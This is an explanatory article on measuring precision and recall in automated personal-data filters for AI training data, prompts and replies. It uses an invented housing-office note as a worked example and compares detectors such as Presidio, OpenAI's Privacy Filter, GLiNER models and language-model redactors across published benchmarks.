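# Precision and Recall in Automated Personal-Data Filtering for AI Systems

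## What does a personal-data filter do, and how can it fail?

A personal-data filter is software that searches text for information about identifiable people and removes or replaces what it finds. Medical researchers built early versions to strip names from patients' notes. AI developers now run filters on language models' training text, users' prompts and the models' replies. Every filter contains a detector, a program or model that marks stretches of text, called spans, as personal data. A detector can miss a real identifier, which leaves it in the text, or cause over-redaction, the removal of text that identified nobody.

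### What counts as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in Chapter I, *General provisions*, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". *What are personal data?*, Utrecht University's handbook for researchers, explains that the person must be living, so the definition excludes data about companies and the dead. It covers names, but also a note that a tenant has asthma, if someone can work out which tenant the note describes. The European Commission has proposed narrowing the definition. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep it as it is, while the European Parliament had yet to settle its position.

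The usual American term is "personally identifiable information" (PII). NIST, the US standards agency, uses the federal definition, which covers information that can distinguish or trace a person's identity, alone or in combination with other information. This definition focuses on identity, and so do filters, which look for a tenant's name but leave a mention of the tenant's asthma. Engineers use "PII" and "personal data" interchangeably for information that identifies a living person or can be linked to one.

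US health law defines protected health information (PHI) as information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or reasonably could. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains that a hospital bill is PHI but a phone-book entry is not, because the entry has no connection with health. The guidance also lists 18 types of identifier, from names to licence plates. Removing them is part of one legal method for de-identifying data. Researchers who test filters on patients' notes usually mean those identifiers when they write "PHI".

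A direct identifier points to one person by itself, though sometimes only for certain readers. A tenancy number is a direct identifier for staff at the housing office that issued it but is meaningless to almost everyone else. A quasi-identifier, such as a job, a town or a date, identifies someone only in combination with other details. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the example of a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council-run block with a broken lift. The description names no one, but a neighbour might recognise the patient at once.

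### Where filters sit, and what they do with a span

Developers can first filter personal data from the pretraining corpus, the text from which a language model initially learns. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and *GlotCC* (2024), a web corpus for minority languages, both include this step. Developers can then filter fine-tuning data, the smaller sets of examples a company uses to adapt an already trained model, often drawn from its own emails and support transcripts. Filtering at both stages matters because a model can memorise strings from its training data and later reproduce them.

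Once a model is in use, personal data also reach it through the prompt. *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well language models redact text, distinguishes this form of leakage from the extraction of training data. Some assistants also search a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the prompt, so their operators filter those documents too. *RAGAL* (2026), a technical-support assistant at a government agency, uses an archive of past tickets in which its developers masked usernames, project codes and fiscal identifiers.

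According to *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), copies of a prompt also end up in the model provider's systems, the application's logs, and the traces that engineers keep for debugging. The paper puts the filter between the assembled prompt and the model so that all of these receive the same redacted text. Redaction takes little enough computing power to run even earlier, on the user's own device before anything crosses a network, and *RedactionBench* (2026) highlights this use. A filter can also run after the model, scanning each reply before the user receives it. Once the model has been trained, this is the only point at which a filter can catch a string that the model memorised.

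Detection and removal are separate steps. OpenAI (2026), in the model card for Privacy Filter, a free detector small enough to run on a laptop, leaves it to the surrounding system to decide what happens to a marked span. The main choices are these:

- **Mask it.** A placeholder such as [NAME] takes the identifier's place. Yashwant and colleagues number their placeholders, so that [PERSON_1] recurs wherever the same name does and the model can still tell a job applicant from a referee.
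- **Swap in a surrogate.** A surrogate is a realistic invented value, for example a different full name. Clinical researchers call this hiding in plain sight, because a real name that the detector missed looks like one of the invented ones.
- **Drop the document.** *Dolma*'s developers masked the spans on pages with five or fewer and discarded any page with six or more, reasoning that a page full of phone numbers and email addresses probably exposes other personal data too.
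- **Block the reply.** This applies to model outputs, where the system can withhold an answer altogether.
- **Send it for review.** A person decides, which is slow and puts the identifier in front of one more reader.

The amount of text lost to a false alarm depends on how the filter handles flagged text. Masking removes a word or two, dropping removes a whole page, and blocking withholds the entire answer from the user.

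### A worked example

Here is an invented note from a housing office:

> Priya Raman rang on Monday about damp at 27 Alder Close. Her date of birth is 2 November 1984 and her tenancy number is TN-558213. Her email is p.raman@example.org, and her brother Tobi answers 07700 900142. Dr Okonjo confirms that Raman has asthma. Grant Mason will fit a Baxter fan, part 4471-2088, on 18 May under the Decent Homes scheme. The Hartley depot holds 12 at £85 each and closes at 17:30 on Fridays.

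Evaluators score a filter by comparing its output with an answer key that people have marked up by hand. Suppose the key for this note lists ten identifiers, and the note also contains ten harmless items (brand names, place names, dates, and numbers) that a detector might mistake for identifiers. Many detectors give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 and mark everything at or above a threshold. The scores below are invented too.

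| Identifier | Score | Harmless item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| p.raman@example.org | 0.99 | Baxter | 0.66 |
| 07700 900142 | 0.97 | 4471-2088 | 0.48 |
| Priya Raman | 0.96 | Hartley | 0.45 |
| 2 November 1984 | 0.93 | 18 May | 0.38 |
| 27 Alder Close | 0.91 | Decent Homes | 0.33 |
| Grant Mason | 0.88 | Monday | 0.08 |
| Raman (alone) | 0.74 | Fridays | 0.06 |
| TN-558213 | 0.61 | 17:30 | 0.05 |
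| Tobi | 0.42 | £85 | 0.03 |
| Okonjo | 0.18 | 12 | 0.02 |

With the threshold at 0.50, the filter returns this:

> [NAME] rang on Monday about damp at [ADDRESS]. Her date of birth is [DATE] and her tenancy number is [ID]. Her email is [EMAIL], and her brother Tobi answers [PHONE]. Dr Okonjo confirms that [NAME] has asthma. [NAME] will fit a [NAME] fan, part 4471-2088, on 18 May under the Decent Homes scheme. The Hartley depot holds 12 at £85 each and closes at 17:30 on Fridays.

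The filter caught eight items, missed two (Tobi and Okonjo) and wrongly flagged one, the fan's brand. OpenAI says its own detector can have similar misses, overlooking uncommon personal names and references that rely on honorifics. The standard measures are calculated from these counts.

- **Recall**, the share of true identifiers that the detector marks, is hits ÷ (hits + misses) = 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80.
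- **Precision**, the share of marked spans that are true identifiers, is hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) = 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89.
- **F1**, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.84.
- **F2**, which gives recall more weight, is 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall) = 0.82.
- **The false-positive rate**, the share of harmless items that the detector flags, is false alarms ÷ all harmless items = 1 ÷ 10 = 0.10.

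Recall and precision come from library science. The textbook chapter *Evaluation* credits Cleverdon, who in 1966 listed them among six measurable qualities of a document-search system. Neither measure includes the harmless items that a system correctly leaves alone, and Flach and Kull (2015) describe precision-recall analysis as suited to problems where those items add no value. The false-positive rate does include them, so it is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as an item. The note has 57 words outside its identifiers, and the filter wrongly removed one of them, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.8%. If only the ten look-alikes are counted, the rate is 10%.

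Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is an even worse guide. The University of Mannheim's lecture slides *Evaluation in IR* (2020) give the example of a search engine that returns nothing and is still 98% accurate, because 98% of documents are irrelevant to the query. A filter that marked nothing in the housing note would be correct on 57 of the 74 words, or 77%. On ordinary web text, where identifiers are much rarer, it would score close to 100%.

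Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common true identifiers are in the text. If the same filter, with the same recall and 10% false-positive rate, scanned a document with ten identifiers and 1,000 look-alikes, it would produce eight hits and 100 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 0.89 to 0.07.

Ford and colleagues note that evaluators can count failures by identifier or by document, where a document fails if it contains at least one missed identifier. The filter caught 80% of the identifiers in the housing note, but the note still names two people, so it counts as a failure by document.

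### Moving the threshold

Each threshold gives the detector a different pair of precision and recall values, which the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, calls an operating point. Three settings for the same detector and the same note look like this:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
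| 0.80 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 10% |
| 0.30 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 50% |

Lowering the threshold only adds marks, so recall rises or stays level. Precision usually falls, because a working detector gives most real identifiers high scores, and candidates with lower scores are increasingly harmless. Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.30 marks five more items, of which only one (Tobi) is an identifier. Precision drops whenever the newly marked items contain a smaller share of true identifiers than the items already marked. It can also rise over a short stretch. Lowering the threshold from 0.65 to 0.60 adds only the tenancy number, which is an identifier, so precision rises from 7 in 8 to 8 in 9.

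The rows for 0.80 and 0.30 have the same F1, 0.75, but show opposite failures. At 0.80 the filter removes nothing by mistake but leaves the tenant's surname, her tenancy number, her brother's name and her doctor's name. At 0.30 it leaves only the doctor's name, but it also deletes the make of the fan, the part number, the depot, the date of the visit and the name of the scheme, so the fitter could not do the job from what remains. F1 does not show this difference because it adds the two kinds of error together. It equals 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + misses + false alarms), so a miss and a false alarm count equally.

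F2 equals 5 × hits ÷ (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms). Each miss therefore counts as much as four false alarms, although the scikit-learn documentation describes this weighting as making recall twice as important as precision. The best threshold depends on the measure used. Of the three thresholds, F1 is highest at 0.50 and F2 at 0.30. When OpenAI calibrated Privacy Filter, it measured precision, recall, F1 and F2 together so that users could choose between caution and coverage.

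Choosing a threshold doesn't settle what belongs in the answer key. The key above treats 18 May as harmless, but a hospital applying the HHS list to a patient's note would have to count an admission date as an identifier. If 18 May were counted as one, recall at a threshold of 0.50 would fall from 8 in 10 to 8 in 11 with no change to the filter. The sample email that OpenAI published with Privacy Filter shows a similar ambiguity, because the filter masks a product's launch date. This is a false alarm if the category covers only dates that identify a private person, as the model card describes it.

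The two errors harm different people. A miss exposes the person in the text, who rarely chose the filter or its threshold, and once copies have reached a provider's logs or a training set they are hard to remove. Over-redaction harms whoever needs the text. In an example from Yashwant and colleagues, a detector tags "pallet jack" as a person on a warehouse worker's résumé, which would hide a skill from the model meant to summarise it. Over-redaction can also go unnoticed. In *RAGAL*'s archive, two ordinary Romanian words got into the list of usernames, and the filter masked them throughout for eleven days, damaging about 3,000 passages, before one of the passages turned up in a search.

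## How do detectors find personal data, and what sets their balance of errors?

Every candidate in the last section's housing note had a score. How a detector produces these scores depends on its design. Four common designs are hand-written patterns, token classifiers, models that take category names as input, and large language models. They tend to miss different identifiers, and each has its own settings for trading misses against false alarms.

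### Patterns, checksums and context words

Microsoft Presidio, a free toolkit, is a widely used example of the pattern approach. The user supplies a text and a list of identifier types, and Presidio returns the spans it detects, each with a type and a confidence score. It finds structured identifiers with regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters such as "nine digits in a row". No such pattern covers people's names, so Presidio uses a statistical model to find them, by default one from the spaCy language library.

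Many harmless strings fit a pattern by accident. Microsoft gives the example of a driver's licence, which could be any nine-digit number. A checksum helps with some identifiers, because their digits must satisfy an arithmetic rule. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Frequently Asked Question* (2012) gives the rule for payment cards. Every other digit is doubled, starting with the second from the right, and 9 is subtracted from any result above 9. The sum of all the resulting digits must be divisible by 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes, but with a final 2 it gives 31 and fails.

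About one random string in ten passes such a checksum, according to *SurrogateShield* (2026), which describes a system that swaps identifiers for invented ones before a prompt reaches a language model. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 order numbers shaped like card numbers. The pattern alone would flag all of them, and adding the checksum would reduce the false alarms to about 100. Presidio gives any string that passes a checksum the maximum score, whatever the surrounding words, so raising the threshold does not remove those 100. The checksum also lowers recall, since a card number with one mistyped digit fails it and stays in the text.

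Context words help where no checksum exists. According to Tessl's *Context Enhancement*, a copy of Presidio's documentation, Presidio by default adds 0.35 to a candidate's score if a relevant word appears among the five words before it, and ignores the words after it. Suppose a nine-digit string starts at 0.30 and the threshold is 0.50. Presidio would mark the number in "licence number 558213904", where the score rises to 0.65, but miss it in "558213904 is my licence number", where the score stays at 0.30.

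The default threshold depends on the software used with the detector. Microsoft sets it to 0, which returns every candidate. NVIDIA, whose chatbot guardrails can call Presidio, uses 0.2 and allows different values for prompts, replies and retrieved documents.

Pattern matching is fast, runs on ordinary processors and gives the same result every time. It works well on rigid formats but badly on almost everything else. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested Presidio on 100 tidy sentences and 560 messy ones, all built from templates and invented personal details. Presidio caught every US social security number and IP address in both sets, but missed email addresses written like "eugenewalker at example dot com" and phone numbers with extensions. Its date rule flagged bare numbers such as 6574, and on the messy text, precision for birth dates was 0.49 with perfect recall.

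*REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, reports that Presidio found only 7% of the most sensitive items, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, language models prompted to do the same task, found 74% and 77%. Presidio's overall F1 of 0.195 gave little indication of how poorly it did on those items.

### Token classifiers

A token classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to assign a label to each token in a text. A further step joins the labels into spans. The model labels the whole text in one pass, so it needs only modest compute. Its categories are fixed during training, and changing them requires labelling new examples and training again.

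These models are good at ordinary names. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's messy text, spaCy's large English model found 95% of people's names but only 46% of places, down from 73% in the tidy set. Many of the missed places were invented towns such as "Salaston", so the test probably overstates the problem for real ones. Missing punctuation also causes errors in span boundaries. For example, the model marked "Raymond Shannon dob 09/20/1987" as a single name. Across all types, recall fell from 0.853 in the tidy set to 0.706 in the messy one, while precision barely changed (0.678 and 0.676), so an operator tracking only false alarms would have missed the decline.

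### OpenAI Privacy Filter in detail

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token classifier, in April 2026. It began as a small language model pretrained to predict the next token. OpenAI then replaced the output layer with one that labels tokens, and changed the model to use the text on both sides of each token instead of only the text before it. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million of them for each token, which keeps it fast.

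It has eight categories: private people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Within each category, a token can begin a span, continue it, end it, or be the whole span. That makes 8 × 4 = 32 classes, plus a background class for ordinary text, for a total of 33. If each word were one token, "Priya" in the housing note would begin a person span, "Raman" would end it, "rang" would be background, and "Tobi" would be a whole span.

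The model gives each token a score for each of 33 classes. Taking the top class for each token can produce inconsistent spans, according to the documentation of Triton AI, a service at the University of California San Diego. For example, the model might label "Priya" as the start of a person span and "Raman" as the end of an address span. Privacy Filter instead uses constrained Viterbi decoding, which finds the sequence of labels with the highest total score among those that obey certain rules. One rule is that a span must begin and end in the same category.

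The total also includes six adjustable numbers, the transition biases. Each bias applies to a particular move, and the decoder adds it whenever the sequence makes that move, so a positive value encourages the move and a negative value discourages it. Software Mansion's *Interface*, documentation for developers who build the model into apps, lists all six.

| Move from one token to the next | Effect of raising the bias |
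|---|---|
| Background to background | Fewer spans |
| Background to the start of a span | More spans |
| Within a span to another middle token | Longer spans |
| Within a span to its last token | Spans close sooner |
| End of a span to background | Favours spans with ordinary text after them |
| End of a span to the start of another | Favours back-to-back spans, such as a name followed directly by a phone number |

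The housing note shows how a bias changes precision and recall. If each candidate is treated as one token, its score is the probability that it is personal data, and the rest is the probability that it is background. The decoder adds the logarithms of these probabilities and picks the highest total. The name Tobi scored 0.42, so marking it adds ln 0.42 = −0.87 and leaving it unmarked adds ln 0.58 = −0.54. The decoder therefore leaves it unmarked. A bias of +0.4 on starting a span raises −0.87 to −0.47, so the decoder marks the name.

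The same bias also makes the filter mark the Hartley depot (0.45) and the fan's part number (0.48). The filter goes from 8 hits and 1 false alarm to 9 hits and 3 false alarms, so recall rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and precision falls from 0.89 to 0.75. A bias of −0.8 has the opposite effect. The filter no longer marks the fan's brand (0.66), but it also misses the tenancy number (0.61), which leaves 7 hits and no false alarms, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.70. For one-token items, adding this bias is equivalent to moving the threshold, and a bias of +0.4 does the same as lowering the threshold from 0.50 to about 0.40.

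The continuation bias affects longer spans more, because the decoder adds it for every middle token but adds the starting bias only once per span. Raising the continuation bias makes the filter more likely to remove a whole address, including the postcode, but also more likely to remove the words that follow the address.

A high-recall setting can produce many false positives. *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (2026), from Tonic.ai, which sells a rival redactor, tested 30 combinations of the two biases that control how readily the filter leaves background text and starts marking a span. The test used four short passages containing 15 identifiers. The most aggressive settings recovered 14 of the 15, but they also marked five times as many spans and tagged words such as "our" and "please" as people. Tonic.ai chose the passages to illustrate Privacy Filter's failures, so this was a harsh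 test.

#### How much the model depends on context

A bias only shifts the dividing line between scores, so it can't separate an identifier from a harmless string that the model scores alike. For many identifiers, the score depends on nearby words. OpenAI tested this effect with three sets of about 1,200 short English examples. A clue came before the value in one set ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571") and after it in another, while in the third the value stood alone. The table gives recall for each set.

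| Category | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| People | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account numbers | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Web addresses | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Secrets | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| **All** | **0.863** | **0.705** | **0.584** |

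An email address can be recognised by its format, but a string of eleven digits could be many things without context. Losing context increased both missed data and false alarms, with overall precision falling from 0.951 when the clue came first to 0.869 when it came last and 0.816 when there was none. A column of phone numbers pasted from a spreadsheet without its heading would look much like the no-clue set.

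The gap between examples with the clue before and those with the clue after is odd for a model that can use text on both sides. It may be left over from pretraining, when the model had only the text to the left. The 0.863 figure is somewhat uncertain, because the model card's comparison of languages lists English recall as 0.956 on what appears to be the same set of clue-first examples.

Distant clues help less. In another test, a speaker said that "marigold" would stand for an electricity account number and gave the number much later. Recall fell as the gap grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data held too few such cases. The model's design probably sets a limit too, because each of its eight layers connects a token only to the 128 tokens on either side, so a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away cannot affect the label.

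#### Disguised formats

OpenAI also tested identifiers written in awkward ways, with 24 to 270 examples of each. Some disguises mainly caused misses. Recall was 0.63 when extra spaces broke up the value and 0.67 when digits became words ("two six eight"). Others hurt precision far more. Recall was 0.98 but precision only 0.56 when "[dot]" replaced a full stop. Precision was 0.27 for email addresses spelled in the phonetic alphabet, because "charlie" and "oscar" look like people's names.

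Some of these false alarms still protect someone. When line breaks split a LinkedIn address, the filter marked "marissa" and "carter-1987" as people. That counts as an error because the whole address should have been one span, but masking would still have hidden both pieces.

### Detectors that take category names as input

GLiNER models take a text and a list of category names in plain words. They compare spans of the text with each name and return the matches, each with a confidence score. A housing office could add "tenancy number" to the list without retraining the model, but the model may find a new category less reliably than one it was trained on.

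*GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes a version with 0.3 billion parameters, trained on 4,910 invented texts labelled with 42 categories. Spans can nest, such as a first name within a full name, so the operator can mask whichever level suits the purpose.

Models in this family balance precision and recall very differently. Zaratiana and colleagues compared several models on 100 legal questions, counting a span as correct only if its boundaries and category both matched. Their own model had a recall of 0.72 and a precision of 0.35, while an older multilingual GLiNER model had a recall of 0.31 and a precision of 0.52. The new model's main error was marking too many words as names, including common nouns and products. Its developers suggest using a separate threshold for each category to correct this.

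### Large language models as redactors

A large language model takes an instruction and a text, and writes out either a redacted copy or a list of identifiers. The instruction helps set the balance of errors, much as a threshold does in other detectors. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) compares a plain request to find "ALL PII" with prompts written to stop models flagging the numbers in maths problems. Developers can also fine-tune a model on labelled examples. In *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Llama model on 2,000 police reports of road accidents, which raised its precision from 0.41 to 0.91 and its recall from 0.83 to 0.86.

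A model that detects personal data by generating text can make errors that a classifier cannot. In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, a small Qwen model had the best F1 on messy text, 0.85, and coped best with typos. But it returned unreadable output for 14 of the 560 messages, so every identifier in them got through. It also labelled many credit card numbers as social security numbers, which lowered its recall on cards to 0.54. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted these as misses because they required the category to match, but a filter that masks everything it finds would still have hidden the numbers. The estimate that this model leaves 21% of identifiers exposed is therefore too high for plain masking.

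Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025), in *PRvL*, studied language models as redactors more widely, and sorted their errors into four types:

- **Over-redaction.** The model replaced "Quantum Bistro", a restaurant, with an organisation placeholder.
- **Under-redaction.** In a sentence about what Jordan emailed on the 22nd, the model masked the date and left the name.
- **Mislabelling.** The model masked "stanford.edu" as an organisation where the answer key had an email.
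- **Invented masks.** The model added a name placeholder to the end of "Thank you for your interest", where there was no name.

The test used 1,000 invented English examples. Some models had been trained for redaction, and others were given a few example redactions in the prompt. The table shows precision and recall counting any mask over the right span as correct, then recall when the mask's category must also match.

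| Model | Preparation | Precision | Recall | Recall, category must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (token classifier) | Trained | 0.907 | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| DeepSeek-Q1 | Trained with instructions | 0.973 | 0.981 | 0.960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Trained with instructions | 0.975 | 0.962 | 0.922 |
| Mixtral | Trained with instructions | 0.937 | 0.834 | 0.553 |
| GPT-4 | Examples in the prompt | 0.886 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
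| FalconMamba | Examples in the prompt | 0.688 | 0.443 | 0.366 |

Garza and colleagues conclude that training with instructions works best, although in their figures BERT, a much smaller token classifier, matched the best language model, DeepSeek-Q1, on recall. DeepSeek-Q1 was more precise, removing about 28 harmless spans for every 1,000 identifiers found, compared with about 103 for BERT.

The classifier did much worse outside its training language. After training on English, it had a recall of 0.92 on Italian text but a precision of 0.30, so it masked far too much. A fine-tuned DeepSeek-Q1 scored 0.99 and 0.996 on the same measures. On a different English dataset, recall fell to between 0.69 and 0.78 for all four models tested, with the classifier at 0.74.

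Garza and colleagues also report a leakage score, the number of unmasked identifier tokens divided by all the tokens in the output. The best models scored 0.002, but this score, like plain accuracy, makes a filter look better than it is because most tokens are not identifiers.

Language models are the slowest option. DeepSeek-Q1 took about 1.5 seconds per 150 tokens, and GPT-4 took about 7.9. At those speeds, processing a million 150-token messages one at a time would take about 17 days with DeepSeek-Q1 and 91 days with GPT-4.

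### Combining detectors and thresholds

Operators can also shift the balance of errors without changing the model. The table below shows how several arrangements perform on the housing note, which has ten identifiers and ten harmless look-alikes. Detector A is the one from the last section. Detector B, also invented, looks only for names, phone numbers and emails. It finds six identifiers, including Tobi, and wrongly flags "Hartley" and "Decent Homes".

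| Arrangement | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, threshold 0.50 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| A, threshold 0.40 | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| A, threshold 0.40 for names, 0.50 for the rest | 9 | 1 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Union of A (0.50) and B | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Intersection of A (0.50) and B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
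| A at 0.30, then a reviewer | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

**Thresholds by category.** Lowering the threshold only for names catches Tobi without removing the part number. Choosing such thresholds requires labelled text that is kept out of the final test. *SurrogateShield* tuned its thresholds on its evaluation data, and acknowledges that this may make its results look better than they should. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) instead sets each detector's false-alarm rate at 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations, then compares how much each one catches.

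A union of two detectors masks whatever either one marks, so it misses only what both miss. For this reason, Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend running patterns, a classifier and a language model in parallel. An intersection masks only what both mark, which removes most false alarms but misses many identifiers. If two detectors' misses were independent, their miss rates would multiply, so A and B, which miss 20% and 40% of identifiers, would jointly miss 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%. Detectors often miss the same identifiers, though. Presidio and spaCy had identical recall on names and places in that test because Presidio calls spaCy for both, so combining them would gain nothing in those two categories.

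A slower reviewer, such as a language model, can check each item that a faster detector marks. In the last row of the table, A runs at a low threshold and marks 14 items, 9 of them identifiers. The reviewer then rejects four of the five false alarms and keeps all nine identifiers. If it wrongly rejected one identifier, recall would drop back to 0.80. Dr Okonjo's name never reaches the reviewer because A scored it at 0.18, below the threshold. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026), a study of software that scans websites for security flaws, states the general rule that the recall of the whole arrangement cannot exceed that of its first stage.

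Some detectors review only their uncertain matches. *SurrogateShield* accepts detections that score 0.85 or more and checks those between 0.60 and 0.85 further. The detector in *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) sends only the most ambiguous matches, such as ages and payment card security codes, to a language model, with one sentence of context on each side.

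Ma and colleagues combined several of these methods on 500 Wisconsin accident reports. Presidio handled phone numbers and emails, and the fine-tuned Llama model handled names, home addresses and codes such as licence plates. For addresses and codes, they ran the model five times, took the union of the results, and had a second language model label each candidate as keep, drop or uncertain. The second model dropped "4647 HIGHWAY 47", for example, because it was the crash location, not a home address.

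With the extra runs and the reviewer, hits on home addresses rose from 5 to 7 out of 11, and false alarms fell from 2 to 0. For codes, hits rose from 13 to 15 out of 20, but false alarms also rose, from 10 to 13. These counts are small. The experiment also added both steps at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Ma and colleagues favoured recall by keeping the uncertain candidates, but an operator could favour precision by dropping them, without changing either model.

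## Why do published precision and recall figures for the same detector disagree?

Three teams have run OpenAI's Privacy Filter on the same benchmark, SPY, and published three different results. *SPY* (Savkin, Ionov and Konovalov, 2025) contains 4,491 medical consultations and 4,197 legal questions written by a language model, with labels for seven kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and ID numbers. OpenAI tested its filter on SPY for the model card. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, included SPY in an evaluation covering 32 benchmarks and 14 languages. Zaratiana and colleagues used SPY to compare Privacy Filter with their own GLiNER2-PII, which scored higher.

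| Tester | Text | What had to match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Legal and medical | Each token | 0.414 | 0.795 |
| Uppala | Legal | Exact span | 0.314 | 0.814 |
| Uppala | Medical | Exact span | 0.324 | 0.818 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Legal | Exact span and category | 0.250 | 0.640 |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Medical | Exact span and category | 0.271 | 0.671 |

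Recall is far higher than precision in every row, and Uppala calls the filter "recall-biased", but Tonic.ai's *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* describes the same model as tuned for precision. On more than 500 of Tonic.ai's own documents, the filter's precision was between 0.77 and 0.85, but it found only 10% of the personal data in web pages and 38% in health records. Tonic.ai had an interest in the result, because the test compared the filter with the company's own redactor, which scored much higher, though the figures could still be right. Every test used the same released model, and much of the disagreement comes from how each test decided what was correct.

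### What counts as a hit

A detector often finds an identifier but gets its boundaries wrong. Suppose a filter masks "27 Alder" in the housing note but leaves "Close" visible. If evaluators count words, the filter has two hits and one miss, for a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.67. If they accept any overlap, it has one hit, and both measures are 1.00. If they require the exact span, the address counts as a miss and the mask as a false alarm, so both measures are zero.

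*REDACT* scored the same predictions on 1,000 records under a lenient rule and a strict one. Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.512 when any overlap of the right category counted, and 0.171 when the spans had to match exactly. GPT-4.1's fell only from 0.597 to 0.558. A GLiNER model scored well below Privacy Filter under the lenient rule (0.320) but above it under the strict one (0.293). The answer key probably accounts for part of Privacy Filter's drop, because it labels a full name three times, once as a whole and once each for the given name and surname, while Privacy Filter marks it as one span.

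Counting tokens usually gives higher figures than counting exact spans. On code files containing passwords and keys, OpenAI reports an F1 of 0.842 by token and 0.617 by span. On SPY, however, Uppala's recall by exact span is slightly higher than OpenAI's by token. According to the model card, SPY contains unusual kinds of account number that lower the filter's recall. These may lower token recall more than span recall, because a missed long number counts as many missed tokens but only one missed span.

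### How the categories line up

Detectors and benchmarks divide personal data differently, so evaluators have to translate one set of categories into the other. SPY has separate categories for names and usernames, while Privacy Filter puts both under private people. OpenAI merged the two SPY categories before scoring. Zaratiana and colleagues required each prediction to match one of SPY's seven categories and described their mapping only in general terms.

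If their mapping treated every private-person span as a name, every username would count as an error even when the filter had masked it. This would explain most of the gap between their figures and Uppala's. Their precision and recall are both about 21% lower than Uppala's on legal text and about 17% lower on medical text. Both measures would fall by the same proportion if some hits became errors while the number of marked spans stayed the same. Usernames make up 21% of the identifiers in SPY's legal text and 19% in its medical text, which is about enough to account for the gap.

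Chance is a weaker explanation. Zaratiana and colleagues tested only 100 documents of each kind, but at SPY's average density these would contain about 625 identifiers in one set and 700 in the other. That is enough to estimate recall to within about four percentage points, and the gaps are 17 and 15 points.

Category choices can also make every detector score poorly. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) merged ten public datasets with more than 80 labels into one benchmark with 48 categories. Presidio had the highest F1 of the eight existing detectors tested, at 0.1385. The paper attributes the low scores to detectors working only on the kind of data they were trained on, but the categories are another cause. The person category includes gender, age, height and eye colour, so a detector that masks every name but leaves "brown eyes" still has a miss. The largest category, with 29% of all mentions, contains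 accounting items from company filings, such as revenue and assets, which are not personal data. A detector trained on those items had a precision of 0.699 and a recall of 0.021.

*Fine-Tuning Over Architectural Complexity* (2026) repeated the exercise with corrected data and 82 categories. A token classifier trained on the benchmark's labels reached an F1 of 0.6455 on about 100,000 held-out records, more than 0.50 above the best existing detector. Existing detectors therefore did about as badly on the corrected data as on the original.

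### Whose data counts as personal

SPY's labels cover only personal details about the author of each text. If a tenant asks for legal advice and names her landlord, her name is labelled and his is not, although the GDPR would treat both as personal data. Savkin and colleagues added unlabelled details about other people and organisations to test whether detectors could distinguish these from the author's own. A detector that looks for any name therefore produces many false positives. On the legal questions, Presidio's recall for names was 0.79 and its precision was 0.18.

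Fine-tuning shows how much of Privacy Filter's low precision came from this rule. After OpenAI trained the filter on 1% of SPY's training examples, precision rose from 0.414 to 0.888, while recall rose only from 0.795 to 0.871. With 10% of the examples, both reached 0.96. The filter could already recognise names and phone numbers, so the extra training probably taught it mainly which ones SPY leaves out.

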